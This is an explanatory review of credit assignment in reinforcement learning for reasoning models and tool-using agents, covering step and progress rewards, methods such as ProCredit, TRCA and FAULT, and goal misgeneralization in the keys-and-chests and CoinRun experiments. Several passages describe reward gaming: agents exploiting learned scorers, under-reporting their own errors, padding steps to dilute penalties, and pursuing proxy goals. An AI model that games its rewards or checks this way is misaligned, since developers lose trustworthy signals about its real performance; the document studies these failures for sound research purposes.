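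Reinforcement learning with this method raised the accuracy of a model based on Qwen3-8B from 81.6 to 91.2 per cent on 500 MATH problems. That gain includes the effect of rewarding correct answers, so it doesn't show how much the graph scores contributed. The model also specifies the connections in its own graph, and a well-connected graph may still contain a false step.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a PRM reintroduces, at the step level, the weakness that developers removed when they replaced learned outcome scorers with programs. The paper proposes using programs to check individual steps too. Each operation declares its input and output types, and a program checks that the step matches them. This check is hard to fool, but it covers only what the declaration specifies, so a step can have the right types and still be useless.

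### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, keep the estimates from repeated continuations but reward only changes in them. If $V(s_t)$ is the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer from the partial solution $s_t$, the reward for the next step is

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.3 and after successive steps is 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and finally 1. If each step's reward is the change in that chance, the rewards are +0.2, 0, −0.3, +0.6 and +0.2. The second step gets no reward because it left the chance unchanged, and the mistake in the third is penalized by the amount it lowered the chance. However many steps a solution has, its rewards add up to the final result minus the initial chance of success, which here is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

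This is potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential. If the estimates are a fixed function of the partial solution and the final estimate equals the actual result, Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem applies, and the best policy stays the same. But if the developer never checks the actual answer, the model can earn a high total reward by ending on a solution that the scorer overrates.

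Setlur and colleagues recommend generating the continuations with a different model from the one in training, which they call the prover. A prover's chance of success hardly changes from step to step if it is so strong that it can solve the problem from almost any partial solution, or so weak that it always fails. The most informative prover lies in between, and it can be weaker than the model it helps to train. When progress rewards were added to the outcome reward, models needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as with an ORM, and their final accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher.

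### What the theory shows

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that the advantage of step rewards is limited in one respect when a learner has a fixed collection of recorded episodes. To find a good policy with only outcome labels, the learner needs more episodes than with step labels by at most a factor polynomial in the horizon.

Jia and colleagues prove that a learner can use recorded outcomes efficiently if the data cover the individual situations and actions that a good policy encounters. The learner can fit step rewards whose sums match the outcomes and then learn from those. This result isn't obvious, because a good policy might take each recorded action twice as often as the policy that produced the data. Over ten decisions, an entire good episode could then be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as common under the good policy as in the data, and one might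 expect the learner to need at least that many times more episodes.

For language models, the condition about coverage matters most. Every partial solution is a separate state, so covering each state near the end means covering nearly the whole solution. As with the sealed lock, random guesses rarely come near success, and the theorem's bound weakens accordingly.

The theorem also assumes that the episodes have already been recorded, so it leaves out how step rewards can guide data collection. For example, a step reward can show that the first half of a failed solution was correct, and the model can use this to direct its next attempts. The theorem considers only the number of episodes, not computing time, the cost of labels or the risk that a model exploits a learned scorer. Jia and colleagues also show that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, which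 supports the rule of rewarding progress.

### When a correct answer is not enough

Outcome rewards are unusually well suited to mathematics problems with numerical answers, because a model rarely reaches the right number by chance. Chance matters more when a question has only a few possible answers. Suppose a model answering four-option questions reasons soundly 40 per cent of the time, always answering correctly when it does, and otherwise guesses at random. It answers 55 per cent of the questions correctly, and about 27 per cent of those rewarded solutions contain unsound reasoning.

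Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete way to measure success, and that process feedback is usually better elsewhere. Their example is education, where a student needs correct steps as well as a correct answer. Low error in the reasoning also helps a user decide when to trust a model. When the model trained on human solutions could decline the 30 per cent of questions with the lowest PRM scores, its error rate fell about fivefold, from 14.1 per cent to 2.7 per cent of the questions it answered. The outcome-trained model's error rate fell about threefold when it declined the same share of questions.

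Checking the final answer fails most clearly for proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a complete proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, then used this score to train a model that writes proofs. An early verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing faults, so DeepSeek trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real. The proof-writing model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for an honest assessment.

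Using a large amount of computation per problem, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students. Yang and colleagues note that training the second checker still requires supervision from people or a larger model.

DeepSeekMath-V2's reward depends on the reasoning but comes only at the end, like the graph scores of Liu and colleagues. A developer can therefore base a model's reward on its reasoning without rewarding each step, and a single score for the whole proof gives the model no reason to add empty steps. However, this doesn't make credit assignment any easier, since a score of 0 applies equally to every line of the proof.

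### Learning from failed attempts

Yang and colleagues had a model use reference solutions to write replacements for faulty reasoning steps. In their method, InT, they also used these replacements as training data. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to imitate the correct steps before the mistake followed by the replacement, then continued training with ordinary outcome rewards.

The results depended on which parts of a solution the model was trained to imitate. After training on the steps before the mistake plus the replacement, it solved 202 of 235 problems at least once. Without the earlier steps it solved 162, because it no longer reached the situations the replacements were written for. After training on the earlier steps, the replacement and the successful continuation, it solved only 111. Yang and colleagues suspect that copying one complete solution narrows what the model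 tries afterwards.

On 40 olympiad-level problems, the original model scored 11.7 per cent. Outcome rewards alone raised this to 23.5 per cent, and InT followed by outcome rewards raised it to 25.6. Most of the nearly 14-point gain that Yang and colleagues emphasise therefore came from outcome rewards. Their published averages also include the training problems, where InT's lead is largest. Over the four test sets alone, the averages are 25.1 per cent for the original model, 32.0 with outcome rewards alone and 34.9 with both. Imitating the complete reference solutions before reinforcement left the model no better on the olympiad problems than it was at the start.

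Outcome rewards remain the usual choice in 2026. Zhang, whose survey covers work up to the end of July, writes that reinforcement learning for language models increasingly relies on them, and Yang and colleagues report that most methods still give each token the credit of the whole answer. Zhang counts 56 methods that assign credit more finely. Of these, 21 concern reasoning and 31 concern agents that act over many turns, where the gap between an action and the final result is longer.

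## How is credit assigned when an agent takes many turns?

A language model that works through tools writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command. Each exchange is a turn. Zhang cites a set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Agents that operate a desktop computer can use up to a million tokens.

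Developers usually train agents that take many turns the same way they train reasoning models, using GRPO with a reward for the final result, so every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls rewarding only the outcome the standard recipe. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says this approach is popular because final outcomes are often easier to verify than intermediate decisions.

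Agents trained only on outcomes can fall into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions. Zhang treats this as a failure seen in particular experiments, not a general law.

### What tools change

An agent sees only part of its environment, whereas a model solving a maths problem can see the whole problem and everything it has written so far. The agent knows a database only through the results of its queries, and a web page may have changed since its last visit. If a search returns nothing, the agent may have searched badly, or it may have made the best choice with the information it had. Zhang notes that most current methods don't distinguish between these cases.

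The actions also differ more in importance. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin an attempt, while untidy formatting usually does little harm. Process reward models, which score steps in mathematics, are hard to transfer to agents because nobody can tell whether a search was useful before seeing its results.

Retrying a step is also slow. If a developer wants eight continuations from each of 64 turns, and restoring the files, browser and database takes a minute each time, restoring alone takes more than eight hours for a single attempt. Feeding the written record back to the model is much faster, but it doesn't restore the environment.

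### Credit as a comparison from the same state

In symbols, Zhang's comparison of an action with an alternative from the same restored state is

$$\Delta(q, \rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[ R(a) - R(a') \,\big|\, \text{same state } z,\; a' \sim q,\; \rho \big]$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took and $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a distribution $q$. The state $z$ includes everything that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can see it. The protocol $\rho$ specifies everything else, such as which policy chooses the later actions and how the program scores the result.

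Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 continuations after editing a file, 8 of 10 after running the tests first, and 1 of 10 after doing nothing. The edit's credit is then about −0.2 compared with running the tests first and +0.5 compared with doing nothing. A claim about an action's credit therefore has to include the alternative it is compared with. Zhang proves that the average of such paired comparisons is an unbiased estimate of the credit if both branches start from the same restored state and follow the same protocol.

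If the state isn't restored, even the sign of an action's credit can remain unknown. Zhang's hidden coin example can be applied to an agent that sends requests through server A or server B. A hidden setting selects each server half the time, and every request succeeds. The last two columns show what would have happened with the other server in two possible worlds.

| Server selected | Observed result | Other server, world 1 | Other server, world 2 |
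|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, server A always works and server B works half the time, so choosing A has a credit of $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ relative to B. In world 2, choosing A has a credit of $-0.5$, although the records are identical in both worlds.

Most methods for agents never restore a state to make this comparison. The methods in the 69 papers that Zhang surveys estimate credit in very different ways. AgentPRM learns a value for each step by temporal differences, and its developers report that this takes an eighth as much data as training on repeated continuations. SWEET-RL trains a critic that is given the correct answer, which the agent doesn't have. Other methods prompt a language model to review a finished attempt and predict what would have happened if a turn had been different. Such scores may be useful for training, but Zhang argues against treating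 them as measured effects until they have been checked against real reruns.

### Comparing actions where attempts cross

GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025) avoids reruns by finding states that several recorded attempts share. It gives each attempt an overall advantage, as GRPO does, then groups the turns that start from the same state and compares the discounted outcomes that followed.

Suppose an agent makes three attempts at a household task and reaches the kitchen holding a mug each time. The first attempt succeeds three turns later, the second succeeds ten turns later and the third fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, their returns from the kitchen are 0.857, 0.599 and 0. The average is 0.485, so before any rescaling the three actions taken there get advantages of +0.37, +0.11 and −0.49.

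This requires no new attempts and no learned critic, but different attempts must reach states that can be recognised as the same. States that look alike may still differ in ways that aren't recorded. If every attempt fails, every return is zero, and there is nothing to learn from comparing them.

Whether GiGPO outperforms GRPO varies with the task and the model. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO had a higher success rate than GRPO on ALFWorld (86.7 against 77.9 per cent) but a lower one on WebShop (65.0 against 71.4 per cent), and the pattern was the same with a 7-billion-parameter model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on ALFWorld, GiGPO beat GRPO by almost 25 points with a 4-billion-parameter model but was slightly worse with a smaller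 one.

### Running the final checks after every turn

Many agent tasks end with a list of automatic checks. ProCredit runs these checks after every turn of training and rewards the agent for changes in the share that pass. If $\Phi_t$ is that share after turn $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with $c = 0.5$ in the experiments.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a request to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off two others, called Gym and Work. Each of three checks is worth about 0.167, and completing the whole task adds 1. In one attempt, the agent reads the list of alarms, declares the task complete and scores 0. In another, it fixes the wake-up alarm and turns off Gym but forgets Work, and scores 0.333. In a third, it does everything and scores 1.5. Rewarding only the outcome would give the first two attempts the same score.

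The method adds two advantages. The first compares the attempt's total with the other totals, and the second compares the reward still to come from each turn with the average over all turns of all attempts. In the attempt that forgets Work, the rewards still to come are as follows:

| Turn | Share of checks passed afterwards | Reward from this turn onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the list of alarms | 0 | 0.333 |
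| Set the wake-up alarm | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Turn off Gym | 2/3 | 0.167 |
| Declare completion | 2/3 | 0 |

Reading the list brings no reward itself, but it gets as much credit as setting the alarm because all the progress comes after it. Declaring completion too early gets the least credit.

These rewards are changes in a potential, so the agent can't profit from undoing and repeating a correct change. But Ma and colleagues don't reset the potential to zero at the end, as Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem requires. Resetting it would give all failed attempts the same total again. Ma and colleagues prove that adding these rewards doesn't change which policies are best when some policy can complete the task every time. Otherwise the agent may give up some chance of success for partial progress. Suppose a success earns a total of 1.5 and a failure that passes 90 per cent of the checks earns 0.45.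 A policy that succeeds half the time and achieves nothing when it fails averages 0.75. A policy that succeeds only 40 per cent of the time but passes 90 per cent of the checks when it fails averages 0.87, so training would favour it.

Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 90 tasks in AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications. The table gives the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

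| Method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Final progress added to each attempt's total | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Progress credited to each turn (ProCredit) | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit with a discount factor of 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

The methods in the second and third rows use the same checks and give each attempt the same total reward, so the difference in their results comes from crediting progress to the turn that made it. Dividing credit more finely, by spreading each turn's reward over its tokens, lowered the smallest model's result to 63.2 per cent, below GRPO.

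The advantage is smaller against stronger baselines. ProCredit's lead over the best outcome-only method was 4.1 points for the smallest model but only 0.2 for the largest, well within the variation between runs. Ma and colleagues attribute the narrower lead at larger sizes to larger models failing less often, which leaves less information for the checks to recover. For the smallest model, in 55 per cent of the groups where every attempt failed, some attempts had made more progress than others.

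Discounting reduced performance the most. With a factor of 0.95, each additional turn takes 5 per cent off the credit that earlier turns get from later rewards, even if the additional turn is necessary. With discounting, the 9-billion-parameter model learned to use 24 turns on hard tasks instead of 31, and its success rate on them fell from 19.4 to 9.8 per cent. Discounting also explains most of GiGPO's poor result with the same progress rewards. With the largest model, GiGPO completed 57.0 per cent of tasks with its usual discount and 74.4 per cent without one, which was still below ProCredit.

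ProCredit needs checks that a program can run before the task is finished. If every check first passes on the last turn, ProCredit can only compare whole attempts, as GRPO does.

### Fixed rules for single steps

TRCA scores steps by rules that a language model writes once, before training. Zhang and colleagues developed it because success is rare early in training. When they sampled attempts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5 per cent failed, and 85.6 per cent of the groups of attempts contained no success. But human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2 per cent of the actions in failed attempts were informative, for example because they ran correctly or made measurable progress.

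For each benchmark, the language model writes fifteen yes-or-no rules. Five detect useful new information, five detect completed parts of the task, and five detect invalid actions such as malformed commands. A program fills in each task's details, such as which object the agent has to find. During training, ordinary code applies the rules to the agent's actions and the environment's responses, without calling a language model.

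The reward for a step has two parts. The first counts every rule the step satisfies, with a penalty for invalid actions. The second counts only positive rules that no earlier step in the attempt has satisfied. In the experiments, the first part had a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 0.8.

Suppose each rule for completed work is worth 0.2. The first time the agent picks up the right object, it earns the full 0.2, which combines a repeatable part and a reward for new achievements. If it puts the object down and picks it up again, it earns only the repeatable part, 0.04, unless the rules for invalid actions catch the repetition. The agent could therefore collect this reward in a loop, as in the three-state task. Removing the repeatable part would close the loop, but when Zhang and colleagues did so, success on ALFWorld fell from 92.0 to 88.3 per cent. They found that removing the reward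 for new achievements did more harm.

The rule-based rewards raised the smaller model's WebShop success to 78.4 per cent, compared with 71.4 for GRPO and 75.5 for GraphGPO, a method that links attempts through the states they share. On ALFWorld, the lead over GraphGPO was 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.7 between runs, so the results don't show that the rule-based rewards work better there.

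### Checking an agent's account of its own errors

In FAULT, the agent reads each finished attempt, learns whether it succeeded and lists its errors. Each entry names a type of error and a step, and quotes that step exactly. A program discards entries whose quotation doesn't appear in that step. This catches invented evidence, but a real quotation can still support a wrong diagnosis.

The next step is to estimate how much each type of error matters. The program compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, so that errors common on hard tasks don't look costly merely because those tasks are hard. Suppose one of two attempts succeeded, and a certain error occurred in shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ of their steps. The model gives the probability that the first attempt was the successful one as

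$$\frac{e^{\beta x_1}}{e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2}}$$

If $\beta = -5$ and one of two attempts made this error in a fifth of its steps while the other never made it, the error-free attempt has a 73 per cent chance of being the successful one. The program chooses the values of $\beta$ that best explain the observed successes, and turns negative values into penalties. The most harmful type of error has a penalty of 1. These penalties reflect associations, so an error may have a large penalty because it causes failure, or because agents that are already failing tend to make it.

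Finally, the program divides a penalty among the faulty steps. Suppose an attempt of ten steps contains one error with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of 0.5. With a penalty strength of 1, the total penalty is $(1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.15$, of which the first faulty step gets 0.10 and the second 0.05. When the outcome is pass or fail, a cap keeps the penalty smaller than the difference between success and failure, so a successful attempt still ranks above a failed one even if it contains more errors.

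FAULT's penalties give the learner something to compare even when all attempts in a group have the same outcome. On ALFWorld, 95 per cent of groups provided a usable signal with FAULT, compared with 72 per cent with GiGPO and 41 per cent with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues had another language model mark the decisive error in each of 300 failed attempts. FAULT gave that step its largest penalty in 82 of them, and GiGPO did so in 21.

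Before this training, the agent learns to write diagnoses by imitating those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The table shows the effect of this preparation separately from the rest, for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop score | Search questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 67.8 | 39.7 |
| GRPO after diagnosis training | 71.6 | 82.2 | 45.7 |
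| GiGPO after diagnosis training | 80.6 | 83.5 | 46.5 |
| FAULT | 91.0 | 88.5 | 43.8 |

About half of FAULT's lead over plain GRPO on ALFWorld therefore comes from the preparation. On the search questions, FAULT did worse than both simpler methods that started from the same prepared model. Search attempts last at most four turns, compared with 15 on WebShop and 30 on ALFWorld, so an outcome reward already arrives close to any mistake. The WebShop comparison is less controlled, because FAULT trained on a score that gives credit for partial matches and the other methods didn't.

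An earlier version that spread the penalty equally over all steps succeeded on 77.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. This suggests that the placement of the penalty matters, but that version also differed in other ways. Keeping the penalty amounts fixed during training reduced success by only 1.4 percentage points, or about two of the 134 test tasks. Zhu and colleagues caution that these runs are not matched controls. The agent's diagnoses were also unreliable before reinforcement learning began. In one test, it placed the main error within two steps of the correct position only 48 per cent of the time, below the 60 per cent standard that Zhu and colleagues had set.

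### Different budgets and possible loopholes

These results don't show which method is best, because the experiments used different models, tasks and amounts of training. Zhang examined 42 of the papers in his survey in full. Nearly all compared their method with one that credits whole attempts, but only 19 gave both methods the same model, data and training budget. Half reported no measure of uncertainty, and only ten repeated the training itself. He says researchers have tested current methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more.

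Finer credit also takes computing time that a developer could spend on more attempts. Zhang found no systematic comparison of these two uses of computing time. In one comparison by Ma and colleagues, after six hours of training on four processors, their smallest model completed 70 per cent of development tasks with ProCredit and 62 per cent with GRPO. The experiments with ProCredit, TRCA and FAULT used models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how well these rewards would work for the largest agents.

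An agent can exploit step scores most easily when it influences the scorer. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Wang that when a model is rewarded for predicting its own step signal, training can improve the predictions without making the agent succeed more often. FAULT faces a similar risk because the agent diagnoses itself. Zhu and colleagues therefore do not apply reinforcement learning to the diagnoses, which removes the direct incentive to report fewer errors.

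Another loophole, in principle, is that FAULT's penalty depends on errors per step, so an agent could halve it by doubling its steps with harmless ones. In the ALFWorld experiments, agents trained with FAULT instead took fewer steps, averaging 12 per attempt at the end of training, compared with about 22 under GRPO. This was partly because successful attempts end early and partly because the penalties discouraged wasted steps.

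## Do agents come to pursue intermediate steps for their own sake?

The reward function in Marklund and colleagues' three-state task mistakenly gave reward for a means as if it were an end. A designer can avoid this mistake by rewarding only the end, but the trained agent may still learn to pursue the means, and keep pursuing it in situations where it has become useless.

### Keys and chests

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and none for picking up keys.

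The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Everything else, including the reward, stayed the same. Suppose a training maze has five keys and ten chests, and a test maze has ten keys and five chests. The agent can open at most five chests in either. It needs every key in the training maze, but five of the keys in the test maze are useless.

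The agent learned with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. In the test mazes, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. These detours brought no extra reward and lowered the discounted return by delaying the remaining reward. Sometimes the agent tried to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing so, leaving chests unopened.

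Koch and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They first called this kind of result an objective robustness failure and later called it "goal misgeneralization". They describe the key-collecting without giving key counts. They also show that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes, but this is weak evidence by itself because the maximum reward depends on how many keys and chests a maze contains.

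### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from the same work. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin on the far right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the normal game, then moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach.

The agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level. The reward was terminal-only and correctly specified, so rewarding only the outcome does not prevent goal misgeneralization.

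Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. The more often the coin was placed randomly, the less often agents ran past it in the test, and even 2 per cent made this failure much rarer. If the training set has 100,000 levels, 2 per cent is about 2,000 levels in which getting the coin is different from going to the far right.

Koch and colleagues also examined what the policy and the value function (the critic) had each learned. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

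They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin is during training. If the policy had been pursuing what the critic valued, the agent would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. The critic had therefore learned to value reaching the wall and the policy had learned to move right, so neither had learned to value the coin.

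### When does an agent have a goal?

Words such as "pursue" are meant in a limited sense here. Koch and colleagues define an agent as having a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. The goal doesn't have to be a separate part of the network.

They also tried to measure this with a method by Orseau and colleagues. The method compares two explanations of a recorded path through a grid. Either an agent was heading for some square, with occasional random moves, or a device was reacting to the cell in front of it by fixed rules. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the agent explanation.

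That probability was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, the same as for a path to the goal's actual position. It was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route. The method can therefore distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is lost. Koch and colleagues generated these paths by rule, not with trained networks, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

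### How a means acquires value

The mechanism proposed by Koch and colleagues builds on ordinary credit assignment. In a training maze, an agent that picks up a key can expect to open one more chest, so the critic's value estimate should rise and the policy should become more likely to pick up keys. With the settings in their experiments ($\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$), a chest opened 50 steps after the agent takes the key passes back only about 7 per cent of its reward directly, so most of the credit for the key has to come from the critic having learned that keys are valuable.

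The critic could learn that a key is worth having as long as there are more chests than keys, or that a key is always worth having. Both rules hold in the training mazes, and the second is simpler.

Koch and colleagues list several features that make an agent more likely to learn a particular proxy. The proxy may be simpler than the true reward, or dense where the true reward is sparse. The true reward may also be hard to predict without the proxy, in which case a larger network might help by modelling the true reward better. They suggest that density partly explains the result with the keys, because picking up keys is less sparse than opening chests.

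Density is probably not the main reason here. Each chest requires a key, so an agent picks up at least as many keys as it opens chests. But chests are so plentiful in training that it soon uses the keys it finds, so pick-ups come earlier than openings but can hardly be much more frequent. Another of their experiments shows that an agent can learn to pursue the wrong feature even when density is not a factor. They trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, and when they then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. The gem's colour and shape had been equally informative at every step of training, so something about the network or the learning algorithm must have biased it towards colour.

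None of these experiments varied only the density of the reward and then measured the learned goal, so they do not test the plausible claim that sparse rewards push agents towards denser proxies. An experiment could test it by training two agents in the same mazes, one with rewards for chests alone and one with an additional potential-based reward, which would leave the best policy unchanged. Comparing how many useless keys each agent collected in the test mazes would show whether density affects what agents learn to pursue.

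### Two kinds of proxy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes proxy goals that produce the intended result as a side effect from those that the intended result helps to achieve. A cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors leaves them clean as a side effect, but it will scatter the dust again if it gets the chance, so that it has more to sweep. A robot whose goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner cleans floors to collect it, but if it finds a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil instead.

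Hubinger and colleagues call the sweeping goal side-effect aligned and the dust-collecting goal instrumentally aligned. These labels are easy to confuse with Koch and colleagues' term "instrumental goals", which they apply to keys because keys are useful for opening chests. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, a goal of collecting keys is side-effect aligned, because pursuing keys in a maze full of chests leads the agent to open chests along the way. It would be instrumentally aligned if, for example, each opened chest released several new keys and the agent opened chests to get them.

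An agent with a side-effect goal stops doing what the designer wants when pursuing its own goal no longer produces that result, as in the test mazes, whereas one with an instrumental goal stops when it finds a better way to get what it is after. Hubinger and colleagues were writing about trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. Koch and colleagues showed that agents' goals can misgeneralize, but not that the agents' networks carry out such a search.

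### Did training ever penalise collecting keys?

The agent may instead have taken the useless keys out of habit, because taking every key was very nearly the best thing it could do in training. Nothing taught it to leave a key behind, so it didn't learn to. On this reading, we needn't suppose that the agent came to value keys for their own sake.

One could separate the two readings by adding mazes in which the habit hurts performance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) did this with its own version of the task, in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a varying share had 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ended after 128 steps, or once the mouse had opened as many chests as it could.

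With ordinary training, which samples levels at random from this mixture, the agents collected too many keys until about 10 per cent of the training levels had plentiful keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that in levels with only 3 chests, the less reward the agents earned, the more keys they carried on average. The same agents did well in levels with few keys, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the game.

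The simple explanation still holds if "never penalised" is weakened to "hardly ever penalised". Training did penalise unnecessary keys, and the agents collected them anyway, but the penalty was tiny. With their discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 20 steps before opening any chest lowers the return from three chests by about 2 per cent, or 0.06. If this happens in one level in a hundred, the average loss is 0.0006 per level. Even an agent that runs out of time and misses one chest in each of those levels loses only 0.01 per level on average.

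The share of unusual levels needed to prevent the problem also varies with the task. It was about 10 per cent in a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, and about 1 per cent in one where it was usually on a dish.

Both readings predict the same behaviour in all these experiments, and to some extent they describe the same thing. Correct credit assignment in training produces a policy that collects keys, and training then puts almost no pressure on that policy to change. The results establish that the policy remains competent and directed in new mazes, but not that the agent would give up a lot to get keys.

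### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training may not rule out a proxy goal if the levels where it conflicts with the true goal are too rare. Suppose all returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy can reduce true return by more than $C$ in a share $\alpha$ of training levels but does not reduce it in the rest. In deployment, the share of levels with this conflict is $\beta$. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, then one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return.

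For example, suppose that 1 per cent of training levels and all deployment levels are costly, with $C = 0.5$. A policy that ignores the true goal can then lose at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists and would pass, but not that training will find it.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. If $V^*(\theta)$ is the best possible return in level $\theta$ and $V^\pi(\theta)$ is the return of policy $\pi$, the aim is to find

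$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \big[ V^*(\theta) - V^\pi(\theta) \big]$$

This is called minimax regret. It works as if an adversary kept picking the levels with the highest regret while the agent trained on them. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in mazes with few chests, so the adversary gives it more and more of those mazes.

The second theorem is that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return under any mixture of the available levels. Because the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could act optimally in every level and have no regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any level or mixture of levels. The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see the whole level.

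Picking the levels with the highest regret would work better than picking those with the lowest return. Some mazes have walls around every chest, so the return is zero whatever the agent does. An adversary that minimized return could fill training with these mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them. An adversary that maximizes regret leaves them out, because their regret is also zero.

In practice, the program has to estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two existing methods. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to those levels. For each method, they compared an exact calculation of the best possible return in a level with an estimate based on the agent's best score so far in that level. For the keys task, the exact calculation checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting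 keys and opening chests.

ACCEL with exact regret avoided goal misgeneralization in all three tasks, even when only one training level in 100,000 was of the unusual kind. But with estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. When a maze has only three chests, an agent with the wrong habits rarely gets a high score by luck, so the best recorded score is too low and the estimated regret is too small. The adversary then fails to select the levels it should. This is the same exploration problem that sparse rewards cause, because the program can't detect a failure until the agent has had a success to compare it with.

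The theorem also requires the unusual levels to be available. If the training mixture contained none and ACCEL's random changes couldn't create any, the adversary couldn't select them. A variant that could turn a maze with few keys into one with many prevented the failure even when the training mixture contained no unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something. A designer can generate almost any level of a game, but it is much harder to see how one would generate every situation in which an office assistant's habits might no longer serve its purpose.

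### When the wrong reward gives better results

So far, pursuing a means has looked like a defect. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, place rewards in an evolutionary setting, where pursuing a means can be an advantage. Their starting point is that the reward an agent learns from and the standard by which someone judges it don't have to be the same. They call the standard fitness. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function that leads a given learner to the highest fitness:

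$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}\big[ F(h) \,\big|\, \text{the agent learns from } r \big]$$

Here $h$ is the agent's whole life, $F$ is the fitness of that life, and the average is over the environments the agent might be born into. No reward works better than fitness itself for an agent with unlimited time and computing power, but a limited agent may do better with a different one.

In the corridor with the key, for example, an agent that acts at random for a life of 50 episodes has only a 27 per cent chance of ever opening the door, but it is almost certain to pick up the key at least once. An agent that also finds keys rewarding can start learning early and will probably open more doors over its life than one rewarded only for doors. If an agent lived for a million episodes, the advantage would be negligible.

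Singh, Lewis and colleagues ran two computational experiments with this framework in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. One placed an agent in a small grid with two boxes it could open. In one version, food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of the agent's life. A search over many reward functions favoured those that rewarded opening boxes, even though opening them did nothing for fitness in the first half. Agents with such a reward had already learned to open a box by the time the food arrived.

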